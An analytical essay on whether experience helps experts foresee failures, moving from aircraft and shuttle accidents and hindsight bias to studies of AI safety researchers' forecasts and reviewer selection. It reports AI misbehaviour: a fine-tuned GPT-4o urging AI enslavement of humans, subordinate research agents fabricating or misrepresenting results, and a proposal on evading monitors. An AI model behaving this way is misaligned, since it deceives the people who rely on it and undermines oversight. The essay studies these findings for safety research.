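Boeing had designed the fuselage to survive a rupture. Metal straps divided the skin into panels ten inches square, so that a crack would turn at a strap and open a small flap, letting the air out safely. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Engineers pressurised a section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice its planned life, and found no major cracks. They also drove 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, and the skin opened in flaps, as they had predicted.

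The test fuselage was new, dry and properly glued. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and flew in salty air, and the glue between its panels had partly failed. Salt water got in and corroded the metal, which put extra strain on the rivets. Tiny cracks spread from neighbouring rivet holes and suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to stop.

Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by a technical belief that was false even though people had good reasons to hold it. Engineers can't test every condition, so they have to decide which ones matter, and they base that decision on the same theory they are trying to test. Boeing's engineers believed that fatigue depended mainly on the number of pressurisations, so they tested the effect of repeated pressurisation and couldn't find out how much age, salt and bad glue would add.

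Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more common in innovative technologies, and to recur until engineers discover the false belief behind them. He contrasts them with Charles Perrow's normal accidents, in which several trivial faults happen to combine in a complex system. The same combination rarely recurs, so engineers learn little from it. If Downer is right, choosing better reviewers can't prevent epistemic accidents, because even an excellent reviewer would have shared the false belief.

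However, people knew more about the joint than this account suggests. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, corrosion reports began in 1970, and Boeing stopped using the design in 1972. Boeing also foresaw the fatigue cracking. In 1974 it told airlines to look for cracks in these joints, before anyone had found one in service. In 1987, after cracks had appeared, Boeing urged airlines to inspect all such joints along the fuselage. The FAA made only some of those inspections compulsory, partly because it inferred from its statistics that those joints were the most likely to crack. The joint that failed on flight 243 was not one of those the FAA required airlines to inspect.

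The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the accident, thought Aloha Airlines had enough information to find the damage. The board's *Safety Recommendation* (1989) mentions that the airline had already found a 7.5-inch crack along the same joint on another of its 737s. A passenger noticed a crack while boarding flight 243 but didn't tell the crew.

Boeing's engineers foresaw that the joint could crack, but apparently nobody foresaw that many small cracks could link up too fast for the straps to contain them. This mattered a great deal because a special inspection programme for older aircraft had left out the fuselage skin on the assumption that any rupture would be small and obvious. Downer's concept fits the false belief about the straps but not the neglected corrosion. As at Tacoma Narrows, engineers had trusted an accepted rule despite signs of trouble around them.

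### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan has a different explanation of how experts come to live with such signs. She set it out in a book about the Challenger launch, which appeared on the tenth anniversary of the disaster, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She calls the gradual acceptance of warning signals the normalisation of deviance. A part behaves in a way its designers did not intend. People investigate, decide they can tolerate it and carry on. When nothing bad happens, they treat that as evidence that the behaviour is safe, and a slightly worse case then looks like a small step.

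Feynman described a similar pattern with the shuttle's seals, which were not designed to erode at all. When hot gas ate away a third of a ring's radius, officials claimed a safety factor of three because rings had failed in tests only when cut three times as deep. Feynman compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge is still standing, but the crack shows that the design has failed and there is no safety factor. The NTSB concluded that pilots and maintenance staff at Aloha had come to regard the classic signs of corrosion as normal.

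Vaughan argues that there were warning signs and that experts explained them away. Downer replies that any working machine has many small irregularities, and that people can tell which ones mattered only in hindsight. I think we can sometimes settle this disagreement by checking whether anyone had set a limit in advance. The shuttle's design allowed no erosion, and NASA had imposed a formal constraint on launches, so Mulloy did not need hindsight to see that the joint was outside its limits. Nobody had set a comparable limit for how quickly cracks in a 737 might join up.

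Vaughan's theory also complicates the idea that knowledgeable people simply go unheard. Normalisation can happen without anyone silencing a critic, and experience can make it worse. Somebody who has seen a fault cause no harm on six flights has more reason to relax than somebody who is seeing it for the first time. A new mechanic at Aloha might have asked why so many rivets had popped. (This follows from the theory, but the Challenger and Aloha investigations didn't compare newcomers with veterans.)

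### Why postmortems can't measure foresight

Investigators know the outcome before they read the warnings. Baruch Fischhoff, one of the psychologists behind the car fault-tree study, measured how knowing an outcome affects judgment in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. Some people read only the description, while others also read that a particular outcome had occurred. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

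People who didn't know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it about 57%. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts people considered relevant. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the result, and they still gave it too high a probability. An investigator who reads Boisjoly's charts today will therefore find them more convincing than an equally careful manager would have the night before the launch, and trying to be fair won't fully correct for that.

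Even investigators without any hindsight bias would miss false alarms, because they study only failures. Suppose an organisation runs 100 projects and 5 fail. People had warned about 4 of those 5, but also about 38 of the 95 that succeeded.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Succeeded | 38 | 57 | 95 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

The investigators open the files on the five failed projects, find a warning in four, and correctly report that 80% of the failures came with a warning. But a manager who has just received a warning needs to know how often projects with warnings fail. Of the 42 projects with warnings, 4 failed (9.5%), well above the rate for projects without one, where 1 of 58 failed (1.7%). Even so, a manager who ignores a warning will see no failure more than nine times out of ten, and may take less notice of the next warning.

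The investigators would find warnings in four files out of five even if warnings predicted failure much better or much worse than this. If people had warned about only 2 of the 95 successes, 4 of the 6 projects with warnings would have failed, or 67%. If they had warned about 76 of the successes, 4 of the 80 projects with warnings would have failed, or 5%. That is the failure rate for all projects, so a warning would not help predict failure.

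In the shuttle program, the launch constraint on the seals applied to six flights that returned safely before it applied to Challenger. Soot got past a ring on at least one of those flights, which made the warning partly correct, although on the eve of the Challenger launch all six looked like false alarms. Thiokol seems to have advised against launching much less often. Lund testified that the company had always been in the position of defending its readiness to fly, which suggests that its advice not to launch deserved more weight than a constraint that Mulloy waived every time.

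A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. If a warning has a 9.5% chance of being right, a precaution that reliably prevents the failure is worthwhile when the failure would do more than about ten and a half times as much harm as the precaution. Waiting for a warmer day would easily have met that standard. But Mulloy complained that NASA might not be able to launch until April, and a rule against any launch below 53°F would have been far more disruptive than one day's delay.

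Accident reports cover only projects that failed, so we can't use them to judge whether veterans foresee more failures than newcomers. Suppose five of 100 projects failed, and one reviewer had objected to all 100. Investigators would find that reviewer's memo in all five failure files, but they would have to read the files of the 95 successful projects to discover that the reviewer had objected to those too.

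## Predictions by AI safety researchers

Measuring foresight requires collecting predictions before anyone knows the outcome, including predictions about projects that go well. A few recent studies of AI researchers come close to this, with tasks ranging from guessing the result of one experiment to choosing between research proposals. None of them compares the accuracy of senior and junior researchers, so none shows directly whether experience helps an alignment researcher foresee failures. But they do show how hard such predictions are and whether people could learn to make them through practice.

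### The insecure-code experiment

Developers often fine-tune a language model by training the finished model further on a small set of examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer contained a security vulnerability and no explanation. As the team expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But in conversations unrelated to code, it also asserted that AIs should enslave humans, gave illegal advice and praised Nazi ideology. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The team called this emergent misalignment.

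Betley, Tan and colleagues did not predict the results they report in *Emergent Misalignment*. Their slides for the paper describe a coincidental discovery that grew out of a project on whether models are aware of behaviours they have learned. Before publishing, they surveyed researchers who did not know the results. Owain Evans, a co-author, said that these researchers did not expect them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Evans's reply in *On Emergent Misalignment*.

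Evans's reply omits how many people took part, how experienced they were and exactly what they were asked. Soligo and colleagues (2026) also mention a pre-registered survey of experts about emergent misalignment, meaning that its organisers recorded their plan before collecting answers. This is probably the same survey. The first paper came out in February 2025 and the news spread quickly, so anyone running a second survey would have struggled to find experts who hadn't heard the result. The two reports should therefore count as one piece of evidence.

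The survey is weaker evidence about researchers' foresight than it first seems. People who "did not expect" the result could have given it a 2% chance or a 40% chance, and even a well-calibrated forecaster might have said 10%. There is also a selection problem, since the team presumably ran the survey because the result had surprised them. Few people survey their colleagues about an experiment that came out as everybody expected, so such surveys, like accident reports, mostly cover cases where foresight failed.

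In the paper's supplement, Betley and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour. If they are right, veterans and newcomers all missed it, so seniority made no difference in this case.

People also sometimes expect failures that don't happen. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which AI agents carried out a research project and wrote it up. Of 11 respondents, 7 expected the agent to cherry-pick its results or to p-hack, which means trying different analyses until one looks publishable. The agents did nearly the opposite, starting with bolder claims and then dropping them in favour of negative results. The worry had some basis, since subordinate agents made up or misrepresented results five times, but the coordinating agent caught every instance. Neither these responses, from 11 people about two papers,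 nor the insecure-code survey can show whether people worry too much or too little.

### Does expecting "something like this" count?

After the insecure-code paper came out, some people on Twitter replied that the result was obvious. One argued that the team had deliberately trained a model to undermine human interests, so broader misalignment was to be expected. Mowshowitz thinks that most of these people misremember what they used to believe. Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight make that plausible, as does the fact that researchers who were asked beforehand gave a different answer.

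Theorists who have worried about AI for many years have a better reply. Some of them had long expected training to generalise in strange, unintended ways, and they see emergent misalignment as one more example. They don't claim to have foreseen its form. Their own examples of what might go wrong include a model that cares about tampering with its reward signal and a model with a moral principle that people can't make sense of, whereas the fine-tuned GPT-4o behaved more like a cartoon villain. They think this mismatch hardly matters, because the main lesson is that nobody can predict how a system will misgeneralise, so fixing this particular problem won't prevent the next one.

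The theorists' expectation counts as a prediction because it would have been wrong if models had only ever learned the narrow lesson in their training data. But it covers a whole class of failures, and the experiment's control groups show how useful such a prediction is. Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, on insecure code that the user had asked for (to teach a class, for example), and on examples of complying with harmful requests. None of these produced similar misalignment. Suppose three forecasters had estimated the chance of broad misalignment for each of the four training sets.

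| Forecaster | Insecure code | Each of the other three sets | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects trouble from almost any training | 90% | 90% | 0.61 |
| Expects trouble from one set in four | 25% | 25% | 0.19 |
| Suspects the set with hidden flaws | 70% | 10% | 0.03 |

The second forecaster is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the cases apart, like the reviewer who gave every safeguard a 20% chance of failing. Only the third could have told a developer which training set to avoid. The theorists didn't publish numbers for these four sets, so they don't belong in any one row. Their expectation is a good reason to test every fine-tuned model on topics unrelated to its training. Similarly, a rocket engineer's knowledge that rushed teams skip tests gives a reviewer reason to look harder, but doesn't show where to look.

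The third forecaster would also have to specify the model and the test. Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and counted answers rated below 30 as misaligned. By that measure, weaker models give almost no misaligned answers, while the share is roughly 20% for GPT-4o and about 50% for GPT-4.1. Asking for answers in the format of computer code raises the rate further. Two people who disagree about whether a training set is dangerous may therefore both be right if they are considering different models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a single rate like this depends on the judge, the cut-off and the choice of questions, and that a loss of ability can be mistaken for a real change in behaviour.

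### Choosing the better of two methods

Researchers make a more ordinary prediction whenever they decide which idea to try first. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) tested 25 researchers in natural language processing, the field that language models come from. The researchers read descriptions of two methods with the same goal, such as jailbreaking a model (getting it to break its own rules), and said which had worked better. The correct answer was the method that did better on more of the benchmarks in a published conference paper. This is close to predicting which of two safeguards will fail, although only one of the five topics was alignment.

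Five researchers worked on each topic, and across all topics, 68% of the researchers had published on their assigned topic. Each had written between 2 and 90 papers, with an average of 18.6. They spent about nine minutes on each prediction and together made 222 valid predictions about 45 pairs.

The majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, when guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the group may have had some skill that the test didn't detect. But its members agreed only a little more often than chance would produce, which suggests that they didn't have much. Individual answers matched the majority 75.1% of the time, while five people flipping coins would match their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's vote helps to decide it.

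Wen and colleagues also picked the most accurate researcher on each topic after seeing the results. These five were right 60% of the time, which Wen and colleagues present as a ceiling on human performance. But if the five researchers on a topic had all flipped coins for nine pairs (the average number per topic), the best of them would have got about 69% right on average. So the 60% is not evidence that any of the 25 researchers had real skill.

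The paper reports how much the researchers had published, but not whether those who had published more were more accurate. A breakdown would reveal little anyway, because luck alone spreads scores on nine pairs by about 17 percentage points either side of the average. The same problem applies to the journal editors, who rated eight pitches each. The overall result still puts some limit on the value of experience. If the whole group averages about 50%, the veterans can be well above chance only if the newcomers are well below it, and there is no obvious reason why newcomers would do worse than chance.

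The outcomes were predictable to some degree. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 earlier pairs with known results and gave it a tool for finding related papers. Before the training, GPT-4.1 had done no better than chance. Afterward, it chose correctly on 77% of the full test set of 1,585 pairs, a result that luck can't explain. On the researchers' 45 pairs, which were harder, it got 64.4%. That is only seven more pairs than the majority vote got right, a difference that could be luck.

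Kahneman and Klein's two conditions explain this pattern well. The descriptions contained valid cues, because a system given thousands of results could use them. The researchers had read many papers, but reading that a method worked is different from predicting whether it will work and then finding out, which few people do 6,000 times. Wen and colleagues also found that mathematical complexity often misled the researchers into choosing the more elaborate method when it was worse. A majority vote doesn't remove a shared bias, and more years of reading impressive papers might strengthen it.

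### Agreement about safety proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten AI safety researchers to score proposals. The researchers came from a research fellowship and an independent safety centre, and had between six months and four years of experience in the field. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote three proposals for each of 45 questions. One proposal was to measure whether a model trying to evade a monitoring system gains anything from having worked inside it. Four researchers independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, much as in the IDEA protocol.

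Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher preferred the same proposal as people in the other pair, who hadn't heard the discussion. This is a sensible precaution, because two people who have just talked tend to agree whether or not they are right.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
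| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The paper's summary reports that agreement rose from 53% to 68%, but the 68% covers only judgments that researchers felt strongly confident about after the discussion. Across all judgments, discussion did not increase agreement. Among the strongly confident ones, agreement rose by nine percentage points, but that increase could easily be due to chance because it is based on 76 comparisons before the discussion and 65 after.

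Agreement is not accuracy, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were worthwhile. But low agreement does limit how accurate people can be. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two researchers each pick it with probability p, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has the probability

p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 53% when p is about 62%, and 68% when p is 80%. If the researchers share some misconceptions, they will agree more often than this for a given level of accuracy, just as ten people with the same wrong theory would agree every time, so their true accuracy would be lower than these values of p.

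Some of the disagreements may not have had a right answer. When Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions, 21% of the disagreements came from researchers weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AIs would behave. Those expectations are predictions that someone could eventually score. In 17% of the disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Long experience should help most with that last kind, which was one of the smaller categories.

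To build a test for AI models, the team kept only 92 comparisons in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores matched these choices 77% of the time. This figure, which the paper calls expert accuracy, measures how well researchers predict what a few colleagues prefer. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 choices, and three of the ten supplied 79. A newcomer with better judgment than these three would lose points whenever they disagreed.

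The scoring guide also built seniority into the answer key. Researchers were to give a 5 to an idea worthy of a full-time, experienced alignment researcher, a 3 to one worthy of a fellow in a training programme, and a 1 to a typical idea from a language model. Scoring this way presupposes that experienced people have better ideas, which is part of what a study of experience would need to test. Baig and colleagues analyse the judgments by confidence and by stage of discussion, not by years in the field. An analysis by years would have been very unlikely to find anything, because there were only ten people and none had more than four years' experience.

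### Predicting misalignment from training data

Evans (2025) ended a talk on emergent misalignment by asking whether researchers could predict such behaviours instead of finding them by accident. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, turned this into more than 5,000 questions. For each question, a forecaster estimates the chance that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy, more common.

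The forecasts are checked against the results of actually fine-tuning the models. Each failure mode has 200 multiple-choice questions, each with exactly one misaligned answer. The model answers every question 20 times before fine-tuning and 20 times after. A failure counts as having emerged if misaligned answers become significantly more common, and by more than harmless training would explain. This happened in about 22% of the 426 test cases, all of which involved models and datasets that the forecasting methods had not learned from.

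Chen and colleagues mainly compare forecasters by AUROC, another name for the C-statistic used in the studies of surgeons. It measures the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where the failure emerged than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. When the team simply described the case to leading AI models and asked for a probability, the models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast the effects of training on themselves scored 0.45.

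A method that broke the problem into parts scored 0.80. An AI auditor first searches the dataset and reports any harmful patterns. A second AI reads the report and scores how deliberately the data push a model towards each failure mode. The highest of these scores indicates how strongly the data encourage bad behaviour in general. A simple statistical formula then combines the scores with how often the failure mode had emerged in earlier experiments and how often the model chose misaligned answers before training. The formula relies mostly on the highest score.

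The formula also helped with calibration. Giving every case a 22% chance would produce a Brier score of 0.17, while the formula scored 0.134 (lower is better). Chen and colleagues also gave the same four numbers to the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol and let it form its own judgment. It ranked the cases by danger almost as well as the formula did, with an AUROC of 0.785, but its Brier score of 0.206 was worse than that of a constant 22%. This fits the older finding that formulas often predict better than clinicians.

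These results are evidence that people can sometimes predict how training will misgeneralise. The data contains valid cues before training begins, and a method that learned from past outcomes could use them on stronger models than it had seen. But the method's designers already knew about emergent misalignment and included the general push towards bad behaviour because of it, so they were forecasting further failures of a known type. In early 2025, before anyone had seen emergent misalignment, the same method would have had no past cases to learn from, and its designers might not have thought to measure the most important cue.

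The multiple-choice questions are also only a stand-in for real behaviour. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a real training set. The resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice test, but the benefit in simulated conversations was unclear. Since each question names a failure mode, a good forecaster on this test might still overlook one that the questions don't include.

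Chen and colleagues compared AI models and statistical methods with one another but included no human baseline, so it is unknown whether an experienced alignment researcher who read the same data would score 0.5 or 0.9. This is unfortunate, because the questions suit people well. They concern real failure modes, have checkable answers, and are numerous enough to give people the quick, repeated feedback that researchers rarely get from their own projects.

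### Experts who chose the experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to its tasks, many of them from leading companies and universities. The eight tasks included selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. An expert decided which experiment to run, an AI agent wrote and ran the code, and the expert read the report and chose the next experiment, until the experiments had used 40 hours on a powerful chip. The score was how well the expert's final entry performed on data the expert had never seen, so it was based on a real outcome rather than someone's opinion.

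Jaffe and Sherburn used the best of at least two human attempts at each task as the standard for judging AI models. The study was not meant to compare the experts, so it does not show how much they varied or whether senior experts did better than junior ones. With an average of three people per task, there are about 24 pairs of people who did the same task. If experience and skill correlated at 0.2, the more experienced person would do better in 13 or 14 of these pairs, compared with 12 by chance.

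The transcripts suggest that good experimenters check whether a result could be due to chance. The experts in the strongest human runs first measured how much the results varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. The AI models seldom repeated an experiment to check for luck. Checking for chance protects people from learning false lessons, which matters a great deal in a field with noisy feedback. People may pick up this habit over years of practice, but a supervisor could also teach it in an afternoon.

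Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how predictable the experiments were, using AI models instead of the experts as forecasters. They gave the models a description of an experiment and the scores of earlier ones, and asked for its score. Predicting the previous score each time gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale. To find out how much error was unavoidable, they repeated 24 experiments nine times each, and estimated that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21. The best models' errors were about halfway between these two figures. Without an estimate of the unavoidable error, it is hard to say whether two people who forecast equally badly lack skill or have both done as well as anyone could.

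### What a direct comparison would take

A study would need nearly 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between experience and accuracy, even if it measured each person's accuracy perfectly. *TASTE* had 10 researchers, *TasteVal* had 24, and Wen and colleagues had 25. Each person would also have to answer far more questions than the roughly nine in Wen and colleagues' study. With 100 two-choice questions, luck would spread the scores by about 5 percentage points instead of 17. The study could use Chen and colleagues' questions, so the main constraint is researchers' time.

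Veterans would be harder to find. The most experienced person in *TASTE* had worked on AI safety for four years, and nobody has spent twenty years studying how large language models misbehave. Researchers could include people with long careers in related work, such as computer security or the theory of AI risk, but they would then be testing whether experience from an older field carries over. They would have to report those results separately from the results for people whose experience was all with language models.

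## Staffing and reviewing AI alignment work

Alignment research organisations have to hire people and review their work before such a study is done. A few results come from AI safety researchers. Research on scientific peer review is a fairly close analogy, since peer reviewers also look for faults in technical work. Rocket and bridge engineering are more distant analogies.

### Hiring in a field with few veterans

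Few people have had a long career in alignment. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) asks readers to take a former manager's estimate of the risk seriously partly because that manager has worked on these problems for almost a decade. In an older field such as bridge engineering, ten years of experience would hardly make someone a veteran.

Machine learning in general has already run short of experienced reviewers. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, report that submissions to two leading conferences more than quadrupled in five years. One of them, NeurIPS, recruited 36% of its 2016 reviewers by asking each paper's authors to volunteer somebody, and 70% of those volunteers were PhD students. In 2020, another conference, ICML, let people nominate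 themselves as reviewers only if they had at least two papers in leading venues and had reviewed for one before. An employer who requires a minimum number of years or papers applies the same kind of filter.

The few veterans are still worth having. They remember failed ideas, including some unpublished ones, and they can teach. They may also have enough standing to delay a release.

The main argument against relying on experienced alignment researchers is that they get little chance to learn from their mistakes. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can verify success and reliably agree, from fuzzy ones, where they can't. Writing the code for an experiment is crisp, while judging whether a model that behaved well in tests will also behave well in use is fuzzy. Nobody can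 safely release a dangerous model to find out, so researchers use stand-ins such as honesty tests and then decide how much the results mean. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgment on many of these tasks is systematically flawed, and that alignment lacks the safe feedback that corrects such errors in other sciences.

If they are right, a researcher can spend ten years making fuzzy judgments without learning which of them were correct. Their evidence is mostly historical, such as nineteenth-century physicists' belief in the aether, and they didn't measure alignment researchers' judgment. But their argument is consistent with Kahneman and Klein's conditions, and it is a reason to hire veterans for the particular crisp skills they have had the chance to learn.

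### What predicts a good reviewer

In *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, Callaham and Tercier (2007) asked whether a journal could pick good reviewers from their CVs. They surveyed 306 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, who had finished their training almost 16 years earlier on average. Over four years, 32 editors scored the group's 2,856 reviews from 1 to 5.

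Working in a university hospital predicted better reviews. Having reviewed grant applications and having sat on an editorial board each did so on only one of the study's two measures. Academic rank, training in critical appraisal and having led a funded project did not predict better reviews. The statistical model containing all these characteristics had a C-statistic of 0.52 or 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5. That looks too low, because the paper's figures for university hospitals alone imply about 0.59, but even 0.59 would make a CV a poor guide to who will review well.

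The paper's summary also lists less than ten years' experience as a significant predictor of better reviews. In the results, the less experienced reviewers had 1.66 times the odds of writing an acceptable review, but this association disappeared after adjustment for the reviewers' other characteristics. Three earlier studies that Callaham and Tercier summarise also found that younger reviewers did better. In one of those studies, at the *BMJ*, time spent on a review did not predict its quality, which counts against the common explanation that younger reviewers do better because they spend more time.

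Range restriction probably hides some of the value of experience here. The journal stops using reviewers who regularly score 1 or 2, so only 7% of the reviews were unsatisfactory. Editors also scored the quality of the review itself, and they could not account for errors that they had missed too.

Planting errors gets around that problem. In an experiment published in 2008, Schroter and colleagues added nine major errors to each of three papers and sent the papers to reviewers for the *BMJ*. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that they invited 607 reviewers. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine errors, depending on the paper. This could understate what they were able to find, because some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper, but a safety reviewer who stops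 early leaves the other faults in place.

The number of errors that reviewers found also varied more than chance would explain. If all of them had been equally good and had noticed each error independently, their counts on the paper with the lowest average would have had a standard deviation of about 1.4, but it was 1.9. On a simple model, this extra spread implies that reviewers' counts on two such papers would correlate at roughly 0.55, if the differences between reviewers last. An organisation could therefore learn much more about a reviewer from a test with planted errors than from a CV.

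It is less certain whether the differences last. García-Doval (2007), in *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers*, wrote to Callaham and Tercier that editors assume a good reviewer will stay good, and that their paper didn't clearly show this. *Peer Review* describes a later study that followed reviewers at a specialty journal for 14 years, in which most reviewers' scores fell over time despite their added practice. The suggested explanations include ageing, competing commitments and editors who came to expect more.

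### Novices chosen by a test

Stelmakh and colleagues tried choosing reviewers by the quality of a sample review. They invited students and recent graduates, mostly from five American universities, to review one unpublished machine-learning paper each. Of the 134 people who handed in a review, the team picked the 52 whose reviews impressed everyone who read them, including the papers' authors where they responded. Those 52 then reviewed for ICML 2020, with a senior researcher to answer questions. Only 12% of them would have met the conference's requirements for self-nominated reviewers.

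The senior researchers who oversaw the reviewing rated each review from 1 (below expectations) to 3 (above), without knowing who belonged to the experiment.

| Reviewers | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Selected and mentored novices | 2.26 |
| Invited by the organisers, mostly more senior | 2.11 |
| Self-nominated, mostly early in their careers | 2.02 |

The novices had advantages besides selection. They reviewed three papers each, compared with an average of 5.4 for the others, and their papers matched their interests better. Their reviews were also about two-thirds longer, and a busy overseer may mistake length for quality. No group of novices was mentored without being selected, or selected without being mentored, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Selection is the more likely cause, because earlier attempts to train medical reviewers, all brief and general, had failed to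 improve their reviews (Houry, Green and Callaham, 2012, *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*).

The selectors chose 52 of the 134 candidates without knowing their backgrounds. Of all the candidates, 36% had reviewed before, compared with 37% of those chosen. Having done the job before made almost no difference to passing the test, although none of these candidates had done it for long.

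Selecting the novices took the organisers two to four days, and mentoring all of them took about half the work of one overseer's job. Stelmakh and colleagues do not suggest replacing experienced reviewers. Their study is the closest evidence for an alignment team that wants to recruit reviewers, because it comes from machine learning and compares people on real work. However, the ratings don't measure how many faults each group caught.

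### One senior reviewer or a panel

An organisation with several good novices can ask whether a group of them would outperform one veteran. Suppose that reviewers estimate the same quantity, such as the chance that a safeguard will fail, and that no reviewer's estimates are too high or too low on average. Suppose also that each reviewer's error has the same variance, which is then the average squared error, and that any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of c.

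To find the variance of the average of n estimates, add the n individual variances to the n(n − 1) covariances, each of which is c times as large, and divide by n². As a fraction of one reviewer's variance, this comes to

(n + n(n − 1)c) / n² = c + (1 − c)/n

As the panel grows, the second term shrinks because people's individual mistakes cancel out, but the first term stays the same because it comes from mistakes they share.

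| Reviewers | c = 0 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

If the correlation between reviewers' errors is c = 0.3, averaging five reviewers' judgments leaves 0.44 of a single reviewer's error variance. To do as well alone, a senior reviewer's typical error would have to be about a third smaller than each of theirs. At c = 0.8, the average leaves 0.84 of the variance, and a senior reviewer whose error variance is 20% lower than each of theirs does better than all five together. Even an unlimited panel of similar reviewers would only match that senior reviewer.

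The key-pressing forecasts give a rough estimate of a realistic c. Individual academics missed by 169 points on average, and groups of five by 114. If the average miss is proportional to the standard deviation, the groups had 0.45 times the individuals' variance, which corresponds to a c of about 0.3. Full professors were no more accurate than their juniors, so the panel was clearly the better choice there.

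In alignment, c probably depends on the task. The researchers in *TASTE* agreed only slightly more often than chance about which proposal was better, so much of each person's opinion must have been individual noise, which averaging reduces. The researchers asked about the insecure-code experiment did not expect its result, and averaging their answers would not have corrected the mistake. Panels should therefore help most with ranking ordinary proposals and least with foreseeing failures that the field's theories don't cover. Five copies of one AI model could be little more accurate than one, because they have the same weights and training data. For this reason, Bowkis and colleagues expect AI reviewers to share even more mistakes than people do.

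Averaging also can't supply knowledge that nobody has, which is why majority votes did not help the language researchers who compared pairs of methods.

The calculation is different when reviewers look for faults instead of estimating a number, because a panel catches a fault if any member does. Suppose each reviewer finds 2.6 of nine errors on average, as in the *BMJ* experiment. If all the errors were equally hard to spot and reviewers missed them independently, three reviewers would find 64% between them and five would find 82%. A senior reviewer working alone would have to find nearly six of the nine to match three ordinary reviewers. Real panels will find fewer errors than this calculation suggests, since some errors are hard for everyone.

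### Five practices

The evidence supports several changes in how teams work, though most of it comes from other fields.

| Practice | Closest evidence | How direct it is |
|---|---|---|
| Recording predictions and scoring them | Forecasting tournaments; surgeons who received feedback | Analogy |
| Judging independently before discussion | Tests of the IDEA protocol; *TASTE* | Analogy for accuracy, direct only for agreement |
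| Mixing backgrounds on a panel | Prize contests for scientific problems; the formula above | Analogy |
| Protecting dissent | Accident investigations | Analogy, from failures only |
| Using senior people where feedback has been good | Weather forecasters, surgeons | Analogy |

Before each experiment, everyone on a team can write down the chance of each possible result. Predictions took an average of nine minutes each in the study of language researchers, and at that rate 100 predictions take each person 15 hours. Someone who predicts one experiment a week will reach 100 in about two years. The team can then use the scores to distinguish a person who is right 65% of the time from one who is guessing, but not a person who is right 62% of the time from one who is right 58% of the time.

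People can game the scores, even though an honest forecast gives the best expected Brier score. If a researcher believes that a safeguard has a 70% chance of failing, forecasting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while forecasting 100% gives a worse one, 0.30. But if the organisation promotes only the person with the best score, exaggerating can improve a researcher's chance of promotion, because forecasting 100% offers a 70% chance of a perfect zero on that question. Researchers can also choose experiments whose results are easy to guess, or steer an experiment towards the result they predicted. The organisation can remove most of these opportunities by giving everyone the same questions and having somebody else run the experiments.

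Slow feedback is a harder problem. Experiments that finish within a week measure the stand-ins that Bowkis and colleagues describe. A researcher could become very good at predicting scores on an honesty test and still be no better than anyone else at foreseeing which safeguard will fail in use. Testing researchers on these predictions is still worthwhile, because someone who can't predict the stand-ins has given no reason to trust their other predictions.

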